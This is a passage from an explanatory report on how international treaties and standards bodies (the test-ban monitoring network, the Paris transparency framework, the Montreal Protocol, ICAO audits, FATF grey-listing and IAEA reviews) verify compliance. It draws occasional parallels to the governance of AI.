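An inspection is harder to stop once it has begun. The team reports within 25 days and then carries on unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They start with the least intrusive methods, such as looking for disturbed ground and measuring aftershocks, and need the Council's approval to drill for radioactive debris. An inspection can last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

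None of this is available yet, because the Council will exist only when the treaty is in force, and any of the 44 named states can prevent that by not ratifying. Until then, the CTBTO can only practise, and it scheduled a full practice inspection in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify it in Russia and China. The vote also helped to prevent the inspections that might have reduced this doubt.

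Governments have hosted and paid for the sensors for decades while inspections remain unavailable, which supports the idea that sovereignty limits verification. But some holdouts object mainly to something other than inspections. India, for instance, complained that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm.

### A very small event near Lop Nur

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of 1 kiloton. It can now identify those of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites research suggesting that the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes near old test sites, where seismologists can compare new signals with recordings of past tests. But a state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This technique, called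 decoupling, can make the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller in hard rock and up to 70 times smaller in salt.

The states that negotiated the ban understood it to prohibit any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Having no lower limit avoids disputes about whether a test slightly exceeded it, but makes some violations nearly impossible for the network to detect. A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang summarises, found that tests below 100 tonnes could still help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help to improve more advanced ones.

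In October 2025, President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He later accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both denied. According to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), Russia said it would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

On 6 February 2026, the US official Thomas DiNanno made a more specific accusation, saying that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide its tests, and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext for testing. Another US official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's old test site. He saw "very little possibility"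 that it was anything other than an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time (CTBTO, 2026). In a second statement, on 17 February, he said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could easily have misread the first as ruling out a nuclear test, which the network could not do.

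The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tonnes. The earlier formula gives between 5 and 18 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, although it is less reliable for such small events. If China muffled the explosion, the true yield would be at least 200 to 400 tonnes. Rombach argues that a yield that large would be unusual for a permitted experiment and therefore points to a nuclear explosion. He also suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of the cavity.

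This argument depends on the muffling, which is in dispute. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two small earthquakes can also follow each other closely. The CTBTO located the two events nearly 60 km apart, whereas an explosion and the collapse of its cavity should happen in the same place. But signals this weak are hard to locate, so the distance doesn't rule out a collapse. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found strong compressional waves, as expected from an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

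The evidence justifies asking China for an explanation, but it does not establish a violation. An inspection soon after the event might have found radioactive gas or a fresh cavity. More than six years later, much of that evidence will have faded.

The United States has since tried to improve its sensors and to arrange site visits outside the treaty. On 30 September 2026 it set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for site visits. The Biden administration had invited Chinese and Russian observers to the Nevada test site, but both countries declined.

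## Self-reporting and expert review in climate, ozone and health agreements

Nearly every state belongs to the Paris Agreement on climate change, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the International Health Regulations. None of the three has an inspectorate. Governments report on themselves, and officials and experts from elsewhere read the reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention has about as many members and does send inspectors, so the size of the membership can't explain why these three don't.

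### A climate report and its reviewers

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party must set and file its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution, and take measures towards it. Missing the target breaks no rule, but reporting is compulsory. The detailed reporting rules are in *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), which the parties adopted under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). In it, the parties promise to apply the framework in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respecting national sovereignty".

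The process starts with a biennial transparency report, which a party files every two years. Its core is an inventory of greenhouse gases, and most of the figures are calculations:

emissions = amount of an activity × emissions per unit of that activity

If a country's power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal, and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes. Fuel sales leave tax and trade records, so this figure is fairly reliable. Methane from rice fields is much harder to estimate, because it depends on soil, water and farming methods. The country also has to state how uncertain its figures are and mark any source it has not estimated, which shows reviewers some of the gaps. Besides the inventory, it reports its progress towards its target, and rich countries report the climate finance they provide.

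A team of experts then reviews the report, usually over one week. Governments nominate most of the experts, and each team has two leaders, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The team sends its first questions at least four weeks before the review. It needs the government's consent to visit the country, and otherwise works from a central office or from home. In the Philippines, six experts from Türkiye, India and Australia spent five days reviewing the figures with the ministries that had supplied them, according to SunStar's *PH, UN experts work together to strengthen climate transparency and action*. A team makes "recommendations" where a country has not followed a binding reporting rule and "encouragements" where the rule is optional. The country can comment on the draft before the secretariat publishes it.

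Reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate. A country could therefore set a target that allows its emissions to double, report the doubling accurately and receive a good review. Developing countries can claim flexibility, for instance by describing uncertainty in words instead of numbers, and reviewers are not allowed to ask whether those countries need it.

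The last stage is a public discussion among governments. Any party can send written questions through an online platform, and the country under discussion should answer them a month before the meeting. It then gives a presentation and takes more questions in a session that observers can watch. A party that is more than a year late with its report still goes on the agenda, so it can't avoid questions by not filing.

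A separate committee handles failures to comply. UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* describes it as "expert-based and facilitative". The committee can open a case when a party has not filed a target or a compulsory report, but it can only advise the party, help it with a plan or state publicly that it has not filed. Countries do not lose access to markets after a bad climate review, whereas an airline can if its home country fails a safety audit.

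### Who has filed

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and around 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. By November 2026 there were 140 reports and 112 expert reviews, and 80 parties had reached the public discussion. These totals come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the climate summit in Antalya. Governments never adopted it because they could not agree on fossil fuels and finance (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

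The Paris Agreement has 194 parties now that the United States has left for a second time. The least developed countries and small island states may file reports when they choose. Only 27 of them had done so by June 2026, so they probably account for most of the missing reports. The countries that haven't reported also make up a smaller share of emissions than of parties. In October, the 137 reports filed by then covered about 85 per cent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

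Second biennial transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. Colombia filed the first on 8 August, according to UN Climate Change's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026). Türkiye and Kazakhstan followed, and the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) announced on 19 November that Azerbaijan had filed its report. Nearly 40 other parties, most of them rich, had filed their inventories by May but not the rest of the report, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026).

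*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an assessment by the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start. However, it finds that the public stage has attracted far less attention from governments and campaigners than its designers expected. This is a serious weakness because the system has little besides publicity to put pressure on countries. The expert reviews are also short-staffed. The UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* reports that more and more of the experts nominated by developed countries have declined to take part because they lack funding or time.

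Supporters often call transparency the "backbone" of the Paris Agreement because they expect scrutiny to push governments to do more than they promised. Van Deursen and Gupta, in *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, question the assumption that compulsory reporting can fill the gaps left by voluntary targets. The size of the gap gives reason for doubt. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports a UN estimate that the pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, whereas limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 per cent. The UN can publish that total, but reviewers may not tell a government that its own target is too low.

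The negotiating record suggests that the climate regime has no inspectors because of concerns about sovereignty. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, the United States wanted outside checks on China's emission cuts, and China refused to let foreigners verify measures that it was funding itself. The two settled on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty, and the Paris rules use similar wording. China's objection is the kind of independent evidence that the sovereignty hypothesis needs. Domain sensitivity doesn't explain the lack of inspectors, because most governments already publish energy statistics and a visit to a coal-fired power station would reveal few secrets. Inspectors would add little for emissions from millions of cars and farms, but they could check power stations and steelworks.

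### Trade limits and money for ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also relies on self-reporting, but it sets binding limits. Its 198 parties must phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam. Developing countries got later deadlines.

Each party reports every year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. The protocol limits production and consumption, and it defines consumption as

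consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 500 tonnes, imports 200 and exports 300 has consumed 400 tonnes. If its limit is 350, its own report shows the violation. The secretariat can also compare the exporter's and importer's reports of the same trade. If one country reports sending 300 tonnes to a neighbour that reports receiving 100, at least one of them is wrong. Neither check reveals a factory that sells only at home and whose output is not reported.

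The Montreal Protocol bans parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Once the main producers had joined, countries that stayed out risked losing their supplies, or their customers if they produced the chemicals themselves. The parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries therefore had both trade and financial reasons to join. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent trade ban.

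When a party misses a limit, a committee of ten parties reviews the case. Another party, the secretariat or the party concerned can refer it. The usual result is a plan with yearly targets and some help in meeting them. The full meeting of parties can also issue a caution or suspend the party's rights under the protocol, including its right to trade.

Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties supported international funding for Russia but restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors later paid to close the factories. Russian production ended in 2000, about five years late.

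### Unreported CFC-11

By 2010 the protocol had banned nearly all CFC production worldwide, and governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam. In *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, Rigby therefore calls it surprising that the gas had been disappearing from the air more slowly since 2013.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, made the discovery using American measuring stations at remote sites. Their reasoning is simple book-keeping. The atmosphere destroys roughly one fifty-second of its CFC-11 each year, so

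emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

If the air holds about 5.5 million tonnes of the gas, about 106,000 tonnes disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, emissions must have been about 56,000 tonnes. Some emissions were expected, since old fridges and foam leak for decades, but these leaks should shrink as the old stock runs out. If the yearly fall slows to 37,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to about 69,000 tonnes.

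The actual increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Weather can also change how fast the gas disappears, so the team tested other explanations, including faster demolition of old buildings, and concluded that new production was the most likely one. EFCTC, a European industry body, replied that the extra gas added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere. This was reassuring about the ozone layer but much less so about the reports, which did not include the production.

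Measurements from the remote stations indicated that the emissions came from eastern Asia, but not from which country. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper. In 2019 Rigby and other scientists published an analysis of air samples from South Korea and Japan. When the wind came from eastern China, the samples contained more CFC-11 than before, and the scientists used computer models of the winds to trace most of the increase to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because large parts of the world have no suitable stations upwind or downwind.

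China inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and tightened its controls, but the quantities it reported finding were far too small to explain the measurements. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in the previous year and back near their old level. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance.

The CFC-11 case shows that independent measurements can greatly help a regime without inspectors. However, it took about five years for anyone to publish the rise, the treaty did not provide the monitoring stations, and two of them were downwind of the source only by luck. CFC-11 has no natural source, so any unexplained increase comes from people. Carbon dioxide would be much harder to trace this way because forests, soils and oceans exchange far more of it with the air than industry emits.

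### The duty to report an outbreak

An outbreak can cross a border in hours, so yearly reports would be too slow for the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the regulations in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of the lung disease SARS.

National officials who learn of a worrying event have 48 hours to assess whether it has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If any two of these are true, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The state must also report even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox.

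The 2005 version also lets the WHO act on information from news reports, doctors or other governments. The WHO must ask the state concerned to confirm the information, and the state should give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses an offer of help, the WHO may pass the information to other governments, but it cannot send a team without the state's permission.

A government can only report an outbreak that its doctors and laboratories have noticed. States assess their own capacity each year, and since 2016 they have also been able to invite a joint external evaluation. The country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on subjects such as laboratories and disease surveillance. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week and agrees on final scores with the hosts. More than 100 countries have volunteered. The scores indicate whether a country could detect an outbreak but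 give little evidence of whether its leaders would report one.

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert, required each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations, and created arrangements to help poorer countries find funding. They also set up a committee of member states to support implementation. Like the Paris committee, it cannot punish anyone. The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

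### What the WHO knew in January 2020

The start of COVID-19 tested whether the world could rely on states to report their own outbreaks. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website and from ProMED, an online disease-alert service. China had not notified the WHO. The WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided information on 44 cases on 3 January.

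The right to use other sources worked well, since the WHO heard of the outbreak within about a day of the first leaked documents. But this right did not give the WHO the facts it needed next. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but other countries received the genome only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official approval. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

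It is unclear how much of the delay was due to concealment. Doctors were dealing with an unknown disease, and local officials had reasons to keep bad news from Beijing as well as from the WHO. An outside team with access to hospitals might have recognised sooner that the disease was spreading between people. In 2021 an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic recommended giving the WHO short-notice access to outbreak sites in every country. Governments would not accept such inspections even after a pandemic that had killed millions of people, and the 2025 amendments do not include them.

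Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant, and their government reported it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations tell states to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but nobody can force them to comply or to compensate the country that reported. Health is therefore a sensitive domain too, although states risk losing trade and tourism rather than exposing military secrets.

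### Help or penalties?

People have long disagreed about how to respond to failures like these. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, states usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the staff, money or control over their own companies, or because change takes longer than expected. They thought sanctions were burdensome to impose and seldom addressed these causes, so a regime should manage the problem with reporting, discussion and help. One of their examples was the Montreal Protocol. Many parties failed to file complete data in its early years, and an expert group found that most were developing countries that could not do so without assistance.

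George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but thought this might only show that the treaties ask for little. They called an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it. An AI company that promises to publish what it would have published anyway has made a shallow commitment in this sense. Deeper agreements offer more to a cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. In its simplest form, a state that weighs only costs and benefits will comply if

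chance of detection × cost of the penalty > gain from cheating

If cheating gains a state 10 units and others detect it half the time, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter it. If a deeper treaty raises the gain to 100, the penalty has to exceed 200 at the same detection rate. Help from other states can lower the gain, for example by making a substitute chemical cheaper, but Downs and his colleagues argue that it rarely removes the temptation to cheat altogether.

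The Paris Agreement gives some support to both sides. In the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many developing countries describe relying on a few trained staff and foreign consultants, and waiting a long time for funds. Governments that want more money have an interest in saying this, but their complaints are consistent with the low number of reports from the poorest countries. Lack of capacity explains late reports much better than it explains weak targets, and it has nothing to do with the American withdrawal. A high rate of reporting would prove little about cooperation, since reporting is one of the few things the agreement strictly requires.

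The Montreal Protocol is a stronger case for the Chayeses, because most parties complied even though it was deep, requiring whole industries to stop producing profitable chemicals. But it combined help with a threat of trade restrictions, and Russia experienced both at once, so Russia's record can't show which mattered more. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, which made compliance cheaper than negotiators had feared.

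The CFC-11 case fits neither theory well. The foam makers cheated to save money, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, but the Chayeses could point to the government's weak control over thousands of small firms. Emissions fell after outsiders exposed the problem and China acted against its own companies, without a formal penalty from the other parties. Publicity worked partly because China could stop the production without giving up anything important to it. A government that expects travel bans if it reports an outbreak has more to lose, so it would still need a reason to report even if better laboratories helped it find the disease sooner.

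## International standards and the audits that check them

A country that reports an outbreak honestly may lose trade and tourism. In aviation, shipping and banking, countries risk similar losses if they neglect international standards, because foreign airports, ports and banks can refuse their business. This threat works only if someone writes a common standard, finds out which countries apply it, and reports the findings to those who can refuse business.

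### How an aviation standard becomes binding

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, writes the standards for international flights under the Chicago Convention of 1944. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A proposal usually takes about two years to be adopted. Expert panels draft the text, a technical commission reviews it and asks governments for comments, and the 36-state Council votes on it.

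ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that a new standard takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval. At least 97 governments would have to object to block one. Member states don't ratify each standard, and a government that says nothing has accepted it.

A state can still opt out. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that can't or won't follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own rules. Suppose a standard requires 90 metres of clear ground beyond a runway, but one country's clifftop airport has room for only 60. The country reports the difference, and foreign airlines can decide whether to fly there. Recommended practices are weaker, and the convention doesn't oblige states to report departures from them.

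ICAO's standards bind states more tightly than the right to opt out by filing a difference suggests. The convention obliges each state to recognise the certificates and licences that other members issue, but only if the issuing state's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. A state that falls short can still make its own rules, but other members no longer have to accept the certificates and licences it issues under them.

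A state that files nothing may be complying fully or may never have compared its rules with ICAO's, so ICAO needs another way to find out what states do. Even states willing to comply fall behind. In a working paper for ICAO's Assembly, the Council was asked to find out why so many states miss the deadlines for certain standards.

### Auditing the regulator

ICAO began compulsory safety audits in 1999, after a rise in accidents. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* says the audits aim to assess whether a state can oversee safety, so the auditors mainly examine the national aviation authority and don't inspect every airline or check every standard.

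The audits look at eight elements of a state's aviation oversight. Five are things a state needs before it can supervise anyone: aviation laws, detailed regulations, a funded authority, trained staff, and technical guidance. The other three are the tasks of supervision: licensing airlines and personnel, inspecting them afterwards, and making them fix problems.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and leave out questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs none. The score is

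effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Every question counts equally, so a country can score well despite a serious weakness. For example, a country might have 700 applicable questions, 450 on its laws, staff and guidance and 250 on licensing, inspection and enforcement. If it satisfies 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, it scores 72 per cent (505 of 700). This is above the world average of about 68 per cent, although the country fails most of the questions about actual supervision. ICAO therefore also calculates one score for the last three elements and another for the questions that matter most to safety.

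The real results have the same pattern. The averages below come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2014 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation laws | 73.9% | 78.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% |
| Trained staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 34.5% | 61.0% |
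| Inspection after licensing | 58.6% | 63.1% | 34.5% | 48.5% |
| Fixing safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

Western and Central Africa now scores above the world average on laws but far below it on making airlines fix problems. Its scores for staff and inspection have improved a lot, so the audits seem to have encouraged more than new legislation, but enforcement lags everywhere.

After an audit, the state has to correct each deficiency and prove that it has done so, sometimes to a second visiting team. If auditors find an especially serious failure of oversight, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". According to ICAO (2025), nine of these concerns were unresolved at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

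### Refusing another country's airlines

ICAO's member countries can refuse to let an airline land, although ICAO itself can't ground one. Since 1992 the United States has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can't open new routes to the United States. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and sometimes bans every airline that a particular country certifies.

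Thailand experienced several of these reactions. In January 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how the Thai regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon refused new routes and charter flights by Thai carriers. ICAO made its safety concern public in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand in December. The Thai government replaced its regulator and had its international airlines recertified. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

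The restrictions applied to careful Thai airlines as well as careless ones, which was unfair to the careful ones but gave them a strong reason to demand a better regulator. Some proposals for AI copy this arrangement by having countries refuse AI products from places whose regulation fails an audit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists ICAO among the models suggested for governing AI.

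The threat of refusal is weaker against a country with little to lose. Russia's airlines had already lost access to European and North American airspace because of the war in Ukraine, so European and North American governments had little left to refuse when ICAO raised its safety concern. Market size also matters, since a refusal by a large market such as the United States can change a foreign government's policy, while a refusal by a small one such as Laos probably can't.

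It is hard to say how many lives the audits have saved. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to later traffic. Accidents fell well below the projection after 1999. ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the audits.

### Inspecting foreign ships in port

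Shipping has a similar system, in which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London, sets the standards and the state whose flag a ship flies has to enforce them. Shipowners can usually choose that state. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have some of the world's largest fleets because they register foreign-owned ships for a fee, and a registry that became too strict could lose customers.

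Countries that receive the ships therefore check them too. Port inspectors can board a foreign ship, examine its certificates, test its lifeboats and fire pumps, and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. Regional groups of port authorities share the results and inspect ships registered in countries with poor records more often. Flying the flag of a country outside the relevant treaty doesn't exempt a ship, because ports treat it no better than other ships.

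The IMO also audits its member states. The audits were voluntary from 2006 and became compulsory in 2016, on a cycle of about seven years. IMO auditors mostly see a government's laws, records and offices, while port inspectors see the ships themselves. Port inspection records can therefore reveal unsafe ships registered in a flag state whose laws and records look good.

### Financial standards without a treaty

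The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has even less formal power than ICAO or the IMO. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created it in 1989 without a founding treaty. It is based in Paris and has about 40 members and, according to Lawfare, a staff of 65.

In its 40 Recommendations, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tells governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, find out who really owns companies, and help foreign investigators. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most as members of regional bodies rather than of FATF itself.

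FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, a form of peer review. Experts from other governments study a country's laws, then visit the country to interview officials and banks. They rate the country on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate how well the system works in practice, for instance whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the report. According to Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, the fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025, will last nearly six years, and will put more weight on results in practice.

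A country with enough poor ratings can be placed on a public list, but it first gets time to improve. Countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring go on the "grey list", and those FATF considers high-risk and uncooperative go on the "blacklist". Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, note that only Iran and North Korea had ever faced a call for countermeasures. They also write that FATF abandoned an earlier blacklist in 2006, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund disliked it, and introduced the current arrangement in 2010.

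Banks react to the grey list even though it doesn't require anyone to act. The political scientist Julia Morse explained why in a book talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. National regulators require banks to examine risky customers more closely and fine them if they don't. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had to pay $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions failures. The rules don't specify exactly which customers are risky, so a bank needs a measure it can defend to its regulator, and a published list of countries is credible and cheap to use.

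Once FATF lists a country, foreign banks may ask for more documents, delay payments, charge more or close accounts. The listed country's banks then lobby their own government for stricter laws, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were among the main advocates of reform.

### What a listing does

Morse found that almost every country listed by FATF passed a strong law against terrorist financing within 60 months, compared with a probability of only about 25 per cent for an unlisted country. Some rich countries, including Germany, took longer than the listed countries.

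The gap is strong evidence that listing speeds up legislation, because FATF told the listed countries what to change and they changed it. But the gap doesn't show that banks were the reason, since governments may have acted out of embarrassment or because FATF's experts showed them what to do.

Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that international banks moved resources away from listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated her analysis of cross-border bank liabilities from 2010 to 2015. Her data covered 47 listed countries, but the model dropped every observation with a missing value, which left only ten of those countries. When they included all 47, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment.

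Their larger comparison left out Morse's controls for other economic conditions, so it isn't decisive. But the effect among her ten countries remained when those controls were removed, so the disagreement comes mainly from which countries are in the sample. Listing may well have hurt some countries and not others.

Lagarda and Verastegui's design is better suited to isolating the effect because it compares financial flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions. A country's weak institutions don't change overnight, so a sudden drop at publication probably comes from the listing, unless something else happened at the same time. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP at the date of listing. A second method, which compared longer periods and used machine learning to choose the controls, gave a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces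 $25 billion a quarter, that is $325 million to $650 million in lost inflows.

The losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, which helps explain why studies of different countries disagree. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after FATF removed a country from the list. Reopening a closed banking relationship costs money, so banks need a reason to do it.

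Other evidence supports this, with varying strength. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Collin, Cook and Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange transfers. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's summary of the results, listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that greylisting correlated negatively with several economic indicators, mainly from 2008 to 2015, but warned against treating correlation as proof of impact.

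### Fairness and box-ticking

The strongest complaint about fairness is that the countries most burdened by the rules had little say in them. Fiji, in Morse's example, might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws if it has little financial crime. When foreign banks leave a poor country, migrants pay more to send money home and some people lose access to banking, although they have done nothing wrong.

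*Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) compared blacklisted countries with weighted averages of similar countries. Blacklisting lowered GDP per person in a third of the countries studied, while news of a major money-laundering case had no such national effect. For some countries, blacklisting may therefore do more domestic economic damage than money laundering does. But much of the harm from laundering falls on people elsewhere, such as the victims of the original crimes, and this comparison doesn't count it.

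FATF partly accepted the criticism in October 2024. It changed its criteria to focus on its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It also now gives the least developed countries more time before it considers listing them.

The other complaint is that governments learn to satisfy evaluators without catching criminals. A parliament can pass a model law in a few weeks, but training investigators and judges takes years. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their findings concern financial pressure and don't show that listing reduces money laundering. That is hard to test because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Morse says that countries with comprehensive laws against terrorist financing suffer fewer attacks, but that this may be because governments that pass such laws also take other precautions.

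FATF now sensibly rates results as well as laws. But its experts still disagree about what an effective system looks like, and a country can raise its number of prosecutions by pursuing easy cases. There is much better evidence that listing a country changes its laws than that it reduces crime.

### Safety advice and binding safeguards at the IAEA

The IAEA's safeguards bind most states, but its safety standards for reactors, waste and radiation are advisory unless a state writes them into its own law or receives the agency's help with a project.

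A government that wants an outside opinion can invite a team of experts, mostly from other countries' regulators and power companies. Some teams review how a power plant operates, and others review the national regulator. The team compares what it finds with the standards, recommends changes and usually returns after a few years to check progress. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires its parties to report on their nuclear power plants and discuss one another's reports every three years, but it has no penalties for poor safety.

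Japan invited a review of its regulator in 2007. The review team judged the regulator effectively independent, even though it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Four years later, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A parliamentary investigation called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator.

In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed reviewing one in ten reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Governments would not accept compulsory reviews, and the plan they adopted that September only encouraged them to invite review missions.

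Safeguards inspections are compulsory and safety reviews are not, although the same agency conducts both at many of the same plants. Neither the difficulty of observing a reactor nor the secrets inside it can explain this difference. Governments accepted compulsory inspections for safeguards but refused them for safety, which is good evidence that their willingness to give up control matters separately from these two factors.

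States have some reason to treat the diversion of plutonium differently from the neglect of a reactor. Diversion threatens other states, while neglect endangers a state's own people first, which gives it an incentive to be careful. The 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, which spread fallout across Europe, shows the limits of this argument. Other countries also have less leverage over a badly run reactor than over a badly run airline, which they can bar from their airports.

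### Why audits miss problems

Auditors can mistake a regulator that exists only on paper for one that works. A country can easily show them laws, organisation charts and training plans, but enforcement depends on whether an official dares to ground the national airline. That official may earn much less than the people she inspects, or report to a minister who wants the flights to continue. In ICAO's results, the world average for fixing safety problems rose by only two percentage points in ten years.

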